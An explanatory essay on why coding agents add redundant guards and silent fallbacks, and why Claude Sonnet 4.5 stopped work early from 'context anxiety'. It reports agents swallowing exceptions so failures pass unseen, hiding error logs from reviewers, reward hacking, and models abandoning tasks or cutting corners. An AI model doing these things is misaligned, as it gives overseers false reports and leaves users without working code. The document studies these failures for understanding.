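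Newer models also show no sign that hedging fades as ability grows. On SWE-bench Verified, the share of a model's code that was needed was unrelated to how many tasks it solved. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks in five languages, that share was lower for models that solved more tasks (a correlation of −0.59). Unneeded code includes much besides guards and fallbacks, so this is only indirect evidence about hedging. Running a newer model on the ParanoiaEval pairs would be more informative and would take 1,200 runs at three attempts per version.

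## A database read that returns zero instead of failing

A redundant null check clutters a program without changing what it does. A fallback can do more harm, because it may replace an error with a wrong answer. Suppose the web shop keeps its prices in a database, in pence, and the user asks an agent for a function that looks one up. A plain version is short:

```python
def get_price(db, product_id: int) -> int:
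    row = db.execute(
        "SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", (product_id,)
    ).fetchone()
    return row[0]
```

If the database is down, or the query names a column that doesn't exist, `execute` raises an exception and the request fails unless a caller handles it. Programmers complain that agents tend to write something closer to this:

```python
def get_price(db, product_id: int) -> int:
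    try:
        row = db.execute(
            "SELECT price FROM products WHERE id = ?", (product_id,)
        ).fetchone()
        return row[0]
    except Exception as err:
        logger.warning("Could not read price, using 0: %s", err)
        return 0
```

Programmers call this swallowing an exception. The function now returns 0 when the query fails, so the calling code can't distinguish a free product from an unknown price. The checkout page would add up the zeros and charge the customer only for shipping.

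If somebody later renames the column to `unit_price`, the plain version shows the next visitor an error page, and somebody fixes the query. The fallback makes every product in the shop free, and the only sign of trouble is a warning in a log.

Goedecke had a similar problem with a system for grouping wiki pages by topic. The natural tool was the Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters in a network. For a job like this, an agent will usually add a simpler fallback in case the algorithm fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The user may then benchmark the result without knowing which method produced it. Goedecke thinks this is worst in prototypes, because people rarely read prototype code line by line. In production code, a reviewer can remove the fallback before merging.

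Some fallbacks are good design. If the shop's panel of recommended products fails to load, an empty panel is better than a broken page, and it misleads nobody. But returning zero when the database read for a price fails gives a false price.

### What the agent didn't know

When the agent wrote `get_price`, it was missing two facts: whether the query could fail, and what the callers would do with the number.

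Database connections do drop, and reading the whole repository can't rule that out. The exception handler is therefore not redundant, unlike the earlier check for whether `order` was null. The problem is that it returns zero when the read fails.

The second fact was in the repository, but not knowing it is a reason to avoid the fallback. An engineer who doesn't know the callers can't pick a number that is safe for all of them, and should let the exception reach a caller that can decide what to do. Under the earlier cost model, a hedge that causes silent mistakes is worth having only if those mistakes do less harm than a visible failure. With a price, they almost certainly do more. A limited view can therefore explain why an agent would worry about the query, but not why it would make up a price.

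Better information helps models handle exceptions. *CatchAll* (2026) gave models information about which exceptions a library call can raise, how the surrounding repository runs the code, and how other repositories handle similar cases. Using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, it beat six other methods, with relative gains of 16% to 222% in the share of first attempts that passed unit tests.

However, the larger of its two benchmarks consists of 120,000 exception-handling blocks from Android projects. Programmers had already decided that the code needed a handler in each case, so the benchmark tests how a model handles an exception and is weak evidence of whether it would add an unnecessary handler. One of the measures also rewards similarity to the original code, so a model could score well by swallowing an exception wherever the original programmer had.

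### What the tests check

Returning 0 doesn't help with a test that expects a price of 1,299 pence. It helps only if the test would notice a crash but not a wrong number. There are four cases:

| Situation | Plain version | Version that returns 0 |
|---|---|---|
| The query works | Passes | Passes |
| The query fails, and the test checks the price | Fails | Fails |
| The query fails, and the test checks only that the page loads | Fails | Passes |
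| The test makes the query fail and expects an error | Passes | Fails |

The third case could easily arise in training. The model's code runs in a temporary copy of the project, where a table may be missing or the database may start late. Many tests of a web page check little more than whether it loads, so an attempt that would have failed can pass if the code returns zero when the read fails.

Only the fourth kind of test penalizes the fallback, and such tests seem uncommon. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. Tests most consistently failed to run error-handling code, such as `try` and `catch` blocks, with miss rates of up to 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. If a test never runs the handler, it can't check what the handler returns.

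The agents' own tests didn't close the gap. Agents changed tests in only 49.6% of the pull requests where they changed the code under test. When they changed both, coverage improved in 35.9% of the Java pull requests and 22.5% of the Python ones.

These figures come from ordinary open-source work, and the tests used in training may be better. The study doesn't measure how often agents add handlers. There appears to be no published count of swallowed exceptions in agent-written code, so complaints about them rest on programmers' experience.

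### A reviewer who sees only the log

Training often uses human judgments as well as tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) asked what happens when those people see only part of what the model did.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. It can discard any error messages by adding `2> /dev/null` to its command. The reviewer sees only a log, and if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have skipped the installation, or it may have tried, failed and hidden the errors. A reviewer who thinks hiding is unlikely will prefer that log to one full of errors, and training on that preference teaches the agent to hide errors.

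The same reasoning applies to `get_price` if the reviewer checks only whether the page loads. Suppose a correct price is worth +1, a visible error −1 and a silent zero −5. If the reviewer believes with probability b that a page which loads is showing real prices, its expected value to the reviewer is

b · 1 + (1 − b) · (−5) = 6b − 5

This is better than a visible error when b is above two-thirds. A reviewer with b = 0.9 would value the page at 0.4 even when all its prices are false zeros and the page is actually worth −5. Lang and colleagues call the difference of 5.4 the overestimation error.

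They define two ways in which a policy, meaning an agent's rule for choosing actions, can go wrong compared with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy increases the average overestimation error and looks better to the reviewer.
- **Overjustification:** the policy reduces the reviewer's underestimation of its work, but performs worse in reality. In one example, an agent turns on a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation succeeded.

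Lang and colleagues prove that a policy must show at least one of these faults if it looks best to the reviewer but isn't truly best, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof assumes that the situation fully determines what the reviewer sees, that training has unlimited comparisons, and that reviewers choose according to a particular formula. It also assumes that the agent sees everything, so the fault comes entirely from the reviewer's limited view. "Deceptive" here means that the reviewer ends up with a false belief, whether or not the agent intended it.

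Applying this to coding habits is an extrapolation, because the theorem is about human preferences and automated tests have no beliefs. But a score based on tests also depends only on what the tests check, so it can reward the same swallowed exception. Overjustification might explain some of agents' extra test runs and visible checks, if reviewers take them as signs of careful work, but nobody appears to have tested this.

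A training method can fail even with an exact model of what the reviewer sees. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent tried to discard errors, so the feedback isn't enough to determine how the reviewer values each case separately. In small simulated tasks, accounting for the reviewer's limited view led to the best policy in three of four settings. The exception was a CUDA setting with this ambiguity.

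The shop has the same ambiguity. While the database works, both versions of `get_price` return the same prices, so feedback on those prices can't distinguish the versions. To tell them apart, someone has to read the code or make the query fail on purpose.

### The case for blaming the reward

The best-known complaint about this habit is Karpathy's (2025) October 9 post about models' fear of exceptions. He blames reinforcement learning but opens with "I don't know what labs are doing". He jokingly asks readers to sign a petition for better rewards when exceptions occur, since exceptions are a normal part of programming. A second post showed an agent's division function with checks so elaborate that readers disagreed about whether it was a joke.

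Goedecke gives the same explanation, but also considers whether agents add fallbacks because they are instructed to in a hidden system prompt (the harness's standing instructions). That seems unlikely to be the main cause, because Goedecke saw the habit in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, which have separate system prompts.

Boris the Brave's explanation combines the reward with something closer to a limited view. In this explanation, agents can focus too narrowly on the immediate problem, especially when a user pastes in error messages without thinking about what the program should do. The agent then wraps the failing call in a handler or a retry. Retries can multiply. If one service tries another three times, and that service tries a third one three times, a single request can fail nine times before anyone finds out.

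Boris the Brave recommends strict static typing, which would expose many redundant null checks but not this fallback, because `get_price` is declared to return an integer and 0 is an integer.

Some programmers also attribute these habits to a change in training. They say older models, such as the original GPT-4, wrote clean code that often didn't work, while newer models train on tasks where the code has to run correctly without a person to debug it. A bug can then lose the whole score, while a redundant check barely lowers it, if at all. These programmers think models would write cleaner code if training made them maintain their own work over many sessions.

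The historical argument applies only partly to coding agents. An agent can run its program, read the error and try again before it finishes, so it doesn't have to be right the first time. But it gets only one attempt at any tests that the training system hides from it, and the extra checks could still help there.

These are informed conjectures, and the timing doesn't settle whether they are right, because labs also changed many other things between the original GPT-4 and current models, including the data. Human reviewers may have preferred code that looked careful, or newer models may have trained on defensive code written by earlier ones.

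No laboratory appears to have published a direct test of why models swallow exceptions. One test would be to count the exceptions a model swallows on the same tasks before and after reinforcement learning. Outsiders could do this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from both stages. A stronger test would train two copies of one model with different rewards, and experiments that reward smaller edits come close to that.

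### How occasional rescues become a habit

A hedge that rarely helps can still become an agent's habit over enough training episodes. Suppose a share s of episodes contain a hazard the agent can't see, such as a missing table. In those episodes, the hazard takes effect with probability q, and the attempt then fails unless the agent has added a hedge. Let c be the penalty for the extra code.

An agent that can't tell hidden cases from fully visible ones has to treat them alike. If it hedges every time, its average gain per episode over never hedging is

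sq − c

If, for example, s = 0.3 and q = 0.1, the gain from hedging everywhere is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 with no penalty and 0.02 with a penalty of 0.01. The gain is positive in both cases, although the hedge saves only 3 attempts in 100.

An agent that can tell the cases apart could do better. With c = 0.01, a hedge gains 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.09 in a hidden case and loses 0.01 in a visible one. Hedging only in hidden cases gains s(q − c) per episode on average. The extra reward for telling the cases apart is therefore (1 − s)c:

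| Penalty (c) | Gain from always hedging | Gain from hedging only in hidden cases | Extra gain from telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.007 |
| 0.05 | −0.020 | 0.015 | 0.035 |

In the first row, nothing in training will remove the hedge from cases where the whole program is visible.

A small penalty may not be enough to teach an agent when to hedge. At c = 0.01, the reward for learning to hedge at all is 0.02, while the reward for learning when to hedge is only 0.007. The second reward is tiny next to the one-point difference between a pass and a failure, so an agent may learn to hedge long before it learns to leave the hedge out. This could produce the pattern in ParanoiaEval, where agents took fewer precautions when they had the deciding fact but still took many. The benchmark can't confirm this explanation, because nobody has published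 the values of s, q and c for those models.

A large penalty can discourage useful hedges. At c = 0.05, always hedging lowers the score, so an agent that still can't tell the cases apart would do best never to hedge, even in the 30% of episodes where a hedge could help.

### Habits that spread alongside success

The calculation assumes that hedges spread because they save attempts that would otherwise fail, but they could also spread without doing so. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes traits that the reward does not target in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*. A trait here is any measurable property of a model's output, such as whether it contains a swallowed exception.

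They found that the average level of such a trait, T, follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a property of the output itself, the equation is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait score of an output (not the share of episodes, as above), and ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the outputs that become more likely tend to have the trait, the trait becomes more common. The equation holds whether or not the trait caused the higher reward.

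A small difference in pass rates can compound over training. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts contain a fallback, and that these pass 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the rest. If each training step changed the probability of an attempt in proportion to its pass rate, the share with a fallback would rise to 20.8% after one step, 74% after 50 and 97% after 100. These figures are only an illustration, because real training updates don't follow this simple rule and the pass rates would change during training.

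Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a small artificial system with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended only on an action's hidden quality, but the trait still became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when it was negatively correlated.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right during training, from 10% to 90%. They also measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it, and the equation closely matched how this effect changed during training.

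The equation is exact under its definitions, but applying it to swallowed exceptions is an extrapolation, because the experiments used arithmetic, not code. The equation also suggests a second version of the reward explanation. A model's more thorough attempts might both pass more often and contain more exception handlers, even if the handlers never run. The handlers would then become more common along with the thoroughness.

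Researchers could separate the two versions by removing the handlers from successful training attempts and running the tests again. If the attempts then fail, the handlers were the reason they were rewarded. If most still pass, the handlers probably spread because they appeared alongside something else that was rewarded. A more reliable test environment would stop handlers from rescuing attempts, but it wouldn't stop them from spreading in this second way. A penalty for needless code could work against both.

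In the artificial system, a trait could not spread, however useful, unless it showed in some action. Imitation therefore helps explain why coding agents swallow exceptions. Human programmers do it too, so a model has seen the pattern before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward only has to make it more common.

### How varied training could favor general habits

Coding agents train on many projects, which may strengthen habits that work in all of them. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

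A rough calculation suggests that the variety of training projects could be one of those pressures. Suppose a model makes 10,000 training attempts spread evenly over 500 projects, or 20 for each. Learning a fact about one project, such as "this database helper never returns an empty row", can raise the score in only 20 attempts, while wrapping database calls in a handler can raise it in all 10,000. If the fact adds 0.5 points each time and the handler adds 0.03, the fact adds 10 points in total and the handler adds 300.

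This argument assumes that what the model learns in one project carries over fully to the rest. It also applies to searching for callers, which is as general a strategy as swallowing exceptions, so more variety could make agents better at looking for evidence. Which habit the model learns depends on the reward, and a score based only on tests favors adding a fallback, which avoids the effort of searching.

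*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to make a related argument about reward-seeking, in which an AI model reasons about what would score well and acts on it. Its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. If training is diverse enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate in the toy model even when it is very rare at first.

An agent can swallow an exception without reasoning about what will be rewarded. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. A well-known example of hacking without seeking is a simulated boat that spins in circles to collect points, with no concept of a reward. An agent that returns 0 because similar code passed in training would also be hacking without seeking. An agent that returns 0 after working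 out that the tests check only whether the page loads would be doing both.

A reward-seeker would have less reason to add the fallback to a prototype that has no tests and that nobody will grade, whereas an agent acting from habit would add it anyway. Goedecke's complaint about prototypes fits the habit explanation better, though a reward-seeker might assume that somebody is always grading.

It is also unclear how generally reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers. An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI found more reward-seeking after more training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this using versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This is a reason not to base an account of coding habits on reward-seeking, though one failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the original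 result.

### When everything is visible but some of it is unfamiliar

An agent can have every relevant file in its prompt and still be unsure what the code does, for instance because it doesn't know the database library. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) shows that this uncertainty has the same structure as partial observability.

Their illustration is a robot that feeds otters at zoos. It can find the otters by reading a map that shows exactly where they are, or by looking through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time. In the zoos it trained on, the robot can learn to read every map perfectly, so the map is always the better choice. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better there to look through the windows. The map contains all the information the robot needs, but limited training leaves the robot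 unsure what the map means.

Ghosh and colleagues formalize this as an epistemic POMDP. The hidden state includes which world the agent is in, out of the many that are consistent with everything it saw in training. They prove that a policy's expected performance in new situations equals its performance in this POMDP if the agent starts with the right probability for each world. They also show that the best policy may take actions that an agent would never choose if it knew which world it was in, so a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to be unnecessary every time.

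This partly supports hedging in unfamiliar code, but it doesn't explain how agents learned to hedge. Ghosh and colleagues mainly argue that standard reinforcement learning fails to teach this kind of caution. The robot learns to trust the map because that gets the best score in training. Standard training would reward a hedge directly only if hazards also went unseen during training, as in the 30% of episodes in the calculation above.

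Their experiments support the point about standard training. They trained agents on 200 levels of each of four video games and tested them on new levels. One method trained four linked policies on overlapping sets of levels, as a rough way to represent uncertainty. It clearly beat a standard method in three games and matched it in the fourth. The agents played from images and wrote no code.

Under the theory, an agent should be more cautious when it is more uncertain, so a blanket habit of hedging doesn't fit. The agent should write plain code against a familiar library and take more care with an obscure one. It should also adjust to what happens. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has to keep guessing the label of an image until it is right. The best strategy is to try the most likely label first and rule it out if it is wrong, but a standard agent repeated the same wrong guess.

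A coding agent can follow the better strategy by writing the plain query, running it and fixing whatever fails. If it is 80% sure the query is right and knows of only one alternative, it will need a second attempt one time in five. This works for a misspelled column, which fails at once, but not for an outage months later.

That strategy works only if the agent sees the failure. If `products` is misspelled in the query, the plain `get_price` stops with an error naming the missing table, and the agent can correct the spelling on its next attempt. The version that returns 0 writes that message to a log, which the agent may never read. The robot's cautious option was to look through the windows, which is closer to searching for callers than to adding a fallback.

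## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the end of its context window

A coding agent can misjudge its own resources as well as the code it hasn't read. In September 2025, the company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hurried or stopped early when it seemed to be running out of room in its context window, even when plenty was left. The problem went away when Cognition made the window look five times as large as the part the model could use.

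### Rebuilding Devin

Cognition makes Devin, a coding agent that plans a job, writes the code and tests it. On September 29, 2025, it released a version built around Sonnet 4.5. *Announcing Devin Agent Preview with Sonnet 4.5* (Marcu, 2025) reports that the model raised Devin's planning performance by 18% and its scores on Cognition's end-to-end tests by 12%. But the model managed its own work in ways that forced Cognition to rethink Devin's design.

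Cognition described its difficulties with the model in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5*. According to Nolan's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025), Cognition called Sonnet 4.5 the first model to be aware of its own context window. Near the limit, the model began summarizing its work unprompted, wrote more notes to itself, and made quicker decisions to finish. These habits are sensible when space is short, but Cognition also saw the model cut corners or abandon tasks when it had ample room. Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety", though the term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

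Sonnet 4.5 consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures. Anthropic calls the underlying feature context awareness in its documentation. It lets the model track its remaining "token budget" during a conversation.

To fix this, Cognition switched on the model's million-token mode, then in beta, and capped its use at 200,000 tokens. The standard window was also 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic's *Understanding the context window*, so Devin had no more room than before. Cognition reported that the model went back to normal and stopped taking the shortcuts.

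### The same room with a different expected limit

Suppose Devin has used 170,000 tokens on a job:

| | Standard mode | Million-token mode with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the model expects | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Tokens it expects to have left | 30,000 or fewer | About 830,000 |
| Tokens it can really still use | 30,000 | 30,000 |

The model's behavior seems to have followed the context limit it expected rather than the real one, because it hurried only in the first mode. If the real limit had controlled its behavior, it would have hurried equally in both.

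A wrong estimate of the remaining tokens is enough to make an agent wrap up early. A sensible agent starts wrapping up when it expects the rest of the job to take more tokens than it has left. With 60,000 tokens left and 40,000 tokens of work to do, it should carry on. If it thinks it has only 30,000 left, it will wrap up, which would be the right choice if the estimate were correct. In the capped mode, the agent has so many tokens left that even a big underestimate leaves more than enough to finish the job.

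The space left in the context window is an unusual part of the hidden state because the harness tracks it exactly and can put the number in the prompt. There is no such number for calls to a function from files the agent hasn't read.

Cognition's fix gave the model a false figure for its remaining context. An agent that expects 830,000 more tokens has no reason to save its notes at 190,000, so the harness has to intervene before the real limit. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of an earlier Anthropic post, describes some agents that tried to do too much at once, ran out of context halfway through and left broken code with no record of what they had done.

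### What a controlled test would need

Cognition's evidence is informal and comes from its work fixing Devin. The company doesn't appear to have published how often the model took shortcuts before and after the change, or to have compared the two modes on the same tasks. It was also redesigning other parts of Devin at the time. Anthropic may also have served the two modes differently, in which case the context limit the model expected was not the only thing that changed.

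A controlled test would vary the stated limit and the real limit separately. In the most useful condition, the reverse of Cognition's, the model could use a million tokens but the prompt would give the limit as 200,000. If the model still rushed at 170,000 tokens, the limit it expected would be the likely cause. Each task should need fewer than 200,000 tokens, so that giving up for lack of room would always be a mistake. The researchers would record how much of each task the model left undone and how many tokens remained when it stopped.

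### Giving up on puzzles

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, studied a related behavior in a setting that is easier to control. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 12 disks take 4,095. Every solution fit within the models' output limits. They then used a panel of language models to check each attempt for complaints that the task was too long to complete.

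Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave up for this reason in 73.4% of its failed attempts and DeepSeek R1 in 66.3%, but Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 10.7%. This doesn't contradict Cognition, because each puzzle started with a nearly empty context window, whereas Devin's trouble came as the window filled. The two studies may use the same name for different behaviors.

Attempts in which the model expressed this worry were 15.3 percentage points less likely to succeed, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. Among successful attempts, those with the worry were 54% longer. The worry may not have caused either difference, since a model struggling with a puzzle will probably write more and may then start to mention its limits.

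Igbinedion and colleagues attribute the worry partly to bad estimates of how many tokens a solution needs. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had expressed worry overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by 19%. However, an error of 24% would make a task seem too long only if the task filled more than 1/1.24, or about 81%, of the available space. Igbinedion and colleagues describe their puzzles as well within the limits, so an average error of this size can't be the whole explanation. The models may also have underestimated their limits, or avoided long answers whatever the limit was.

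The measure is also unreliable when the model abandons an attempt. An abandoned attempt uses few tokens, so if the model estimates the length of a full solution, it will appear to overestimate even if its figure is correct.

Their training experiment gives stronger evidence. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on successful reasoning that contained no such worry, using puzzles with even numbers of disks. They then tested it on odd numbers:

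| Disks | Attempts with worry, before training | Attempts with worry, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 2% |
| 5 | 28% | 12% |
| 7 | 63% | 34% |

After training on successful reasoning without worry, the model solved 25 of 30 five-disk puzzles, up from 23. A second copy, trained on the same amount of successful reasoning with worried examples left in, solved only 14, so the difference probably comes from removing those examples. A model can learn to express less worry, whatever first caused it.

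### Training inside a fixed window

On the day of Cognition's announcement, Kellogg (2025) guessed in *Sonnet 4.5 is not fungible* that Anthropic had trained the habits of Claude Code into the model. Summarizing near the context limit resembles compaction, and writing notes to files resembles the way subagents can pass on their work. Anthropic also released a memory tool and context editing alongside Sonnet 4.5, so it may well have trained the model to use them. Such training would explain the summaries and notes better than it would explain the unfinished tasks.

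One conjecture about the unfinished tasks is that Sonnet 4.5 trained in a fixed context window, where an attempt failed if it ran out of room. Suppose an agent has used 170,000 of its 200,000 tokens. A quick finish passes the tests 45% of the time. A thorough finish would pass 80% of the time with enough room, but half of these attempts run out, so only 40% pass. Training would favor the quick finish. In a harness that compacts the conversation, running out of room no longer ends the attempt, so the thorough finish would pass close to 80% of the time. The model may still choose the quick finish out of habit from training.

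This could also explain why the model underestimated its remaining context. Stopping 10,000 tokens too early might do little harm to an attempt, but going over the limit would ruin it, so training would favor underestimates.

Another possible cause is a penalty on long attempts, which would teach a model to stop early whatever the size of its window. In that case, raising the limit the model expects shouldn't help much. Cognition's report, if accurate, fits the fixed-window conjecture better. No laboratory appears to have published evidence for either cause.

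### Context resets and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic ran into the same behavior as Cognition in its own work on agents that build whole applications over several hours. Its engineering post describing the behavior, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) covered in April, defines context anxiety as wrapping up too soon when models approach "what they believe is their context limit".

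Compaction alone did not solve the problem for Sonnet 4.5, so Anthropic used context resets. In a reset, the harness clears the window and starts a fresh agent with a structured record of the work so far and the next steps. Each reset uses extra tokens and time, and the new agent has only the information in the record.

Compaction alone didn't stop the model from hurrying, which is odd because it frees much of the context window, and a model that tracked its remaining room accurately should have slowed down. Anthropic attributes this to compaction not giving the agent a clean slate, but doesn't identify what carries over. The summary may make the job sound nearly finished, or the model may not update its estimate of the room left. Either way, the expected limit may not be the only influence on the behavior.

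Anthropic's prompting guide from October 2025 suggested the simpler remedy of telling the model that the harness would compact its context automatically and that it should not stop early. Unlike Cognition's fix, this corrects the model's expectation with a true statement. The guide gives no figures on how well it worked.

The behavior faded with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says it was "gone" when the same harness ran the new model, while the earlier post says Opus 4.5 "largely removed" it. Anthropic dropped the resets and let the agent work in one continuous session with compaction. A larger context window probably isn't the reason, since Opus 4.5 isn't on Anthropic's list of models with million-token windows. A change in training seems more likely, but Anthropic has not explained what changed.

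*Scaling Managed Agents* calls the leftover resets "dead weight". Engineers had added them for a good reason, and the harness still worked after that reason had gone, so the resets had become much like a preserved interface in a program. Anthropic later simplified its harness by removing one component at a time and checking the effect.

### Models in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic's main models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, had million-token windows, so an ordinary job would rarely bring them near the limit. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story from July 2026, reports that Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night. This is weak evidence that newer models finish their work, because companies publish customer stories to promote their products, and a model could work all night and still leave parts of a job undone.

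Stopping early has not disappeared. Some users report that Opus 4.6 stopped work on large tasks with poor excuses long before its million-token window was full, so a lack of room does not obviously explain it. The cause could be a penalty on length during training or a habit left over from training with smaller windows. Nobody appears to have published rates of context anxiety for the newest models, so it is unclear how much of the original behavior remains.

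### Unfinished work and redundant guards

Context anxiety and redundant guards are both responses to a danger that the agent expects but that isn't there. Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up because it expected to run out of room, just as an agent may write a null check because it expects a caller to pass a null. If the limited-view explanation is right, correcting the expectation should end the behavior. Raising the expected limit apparently did so for Sonnet 4.5, but agents in ParanoiaEval still took about half as many precautions when the deciding fact was available as when it wasn't. One reason may be that a token limit is a single, obviously relevant number, unlike many facts in a repository.

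A redundant guard adds unnecessary code, whereas wrapping up early leaves out requested work and may even leave out a guard the program needs. A missing feature can easily cause a test to fail, unlike a redundant guard. This may be why context anxiety faded with Opus 4.5 while redundant precautions remained common in later models.

An agent that expects to run out of context might also hedge more. In the shipping example, searching for callers took an effort of k = 1 and was better than adding a default, which had a loss of 2. If a shrinking budget raised k to 3, the expected loss from searching would be 3 + 0.05 × 2 = 3.1, and the default would become the better choice. An agent near its expected limit might therefore write `country: str = "GB"` without looking for other callers.

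Nobody appears to have tested this. Researchers could run an agent in Cognition's two modes on the same tasks and count how often it searches for callers before adding a default.

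## Training models to make small edits

Over-editing means rewriting more of a program than a fix needs. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured it in tasks where the model could see all the code it was repairing, then trained a small model to do it less. Their study is a better test of what a reward can do than ParanoiaEval, which varied the evidence but not the training.

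The paper seems to have grown out of a blog post, *Coding Models Are Doing Too Much*, which programmers discussed on Hacker News (2026) in April. The blogger's username, nreHieW, is "Wei Hern" spelled backwards, and the paper's code is in an account with the same name.

### A bug whose smallest fix is known

Zhu and colleagues took 400 Python problems from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that supplies a correct solution and tests for each problem. They planted one or two small faults in each solution, such as `<=` in place of `<` or an off-by-one list index, and kept the faulty version only if it failed the tests. Undoing the faults gives a known minimal fix, which changes a single token in half the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

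The model received a description of what the function should do and the complete faulty function, about ten lines on average. There were no other files, so unread code can't explain anything the model added. But the model didn't see the tests and had no information about possible inputs beyond those in the description, so a guard could still be a response to that uncertainty.

The prompt also told the model not to change the function's signature or default arguments. This rules out excess default parameters, so the study is mainly relevant to guards and fallbacks.

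### Measuring the excess

Suppose somebody has planted a fault in the web shop's function, adding price and quantity instead of multiplying them:

```python
def order_total(order):
    total = 0
    for line in order.lines:
        total += line.price + line.quantity
    return total
```

The fix is one character. A model might return this instead:

```python
def order_total(order):
    if order is None:
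        return 0
    try:
        total = 0
        for line in order.lines:
            total += line.price * line.quantity
        return total
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The study's main measure is an edit distance. It counts the fewest tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, and divides by the length of the longer version. Tokens here are Python's own units, such as names and operators. If C is the faulty code, G the reference fix and M the model's version, then

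Excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

The body of the faulty function has 21 tokens and the reference fix replaces one, so d(G, C) = 1/21, or 0.048. The model's version replaces one token and inserts 14, which brings the body to 35 tokens, so d(M, C) = 15/35, or 0.429, and the excess is 0.38. The same additions to a 200-token function would give an excess of only 0.065, so the score is a poor measure of the number of guards unless you know how long the function was.

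The other measure, added cognitive complexity, estimates how much harder the control flow is to follow. By the usual rules, each loop, branch or exception handler adds a point, and nesting adds more. The reference fix scores 1 for its loop. The model's version scores 3, for the `if`, the loop and the `except`, so its added complexity is 2.

Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without seeing the scores. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess 94.8% of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were legitimate alternative fixes, so the measure penalizes some reasonable work.

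### Results by model

These results are for eight of the models, all with reasoning on. The last two columns come from a second run in which the request also included an instruction to preserve the original code.

| Model | Passed | Excess | Added complexity | Passed, asked to preserve | Excess, asked to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.20 | 92.0% | 0.033 |
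| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 | 93.0% | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 | 87.7% | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85.0% | 0.149 | 0.54 | 89.0% | 0.079 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 | 77.0% | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 | 83.3% | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 | 81.0% | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 | 78.5% | 0.228 |

In one task, the fix was a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation, type conversion and handling for missing numbers. Its version passed the same five tests as the one-line fix.

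Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 label 8,195 working repairs by five frontier models. The published shares add up to about a quarter of these repairs containing broad new validation, checks or fallbacks, which is a lot for functions with no hidden files. In the 530 repairs with the largest excess, the share was about two-thirds, or 53% without GPT-5.5's own repairs.

Faults in list slices led to the largest excess, 0.353 on average, although models fixed 87% of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a small fault of this kind leads the model to treat the rest of the function as unreliable. Some caution is reasonable, because code with one bug may well have another, and reading the whole function doesn't rule that out.

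More capable models didn't reliably make smaller edits. Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the excess rose from 0.108 for the 14-billion-parameter model to 0.127 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Turning on reasoning helped some models and hurt others.

### Asking for the original code back

The ordinary request ended with "Fix and complete my function." The second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Across 50 model settings, that clause cut the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added complexity by 26.6%. The pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, so on average the extra code had not helped models pass.

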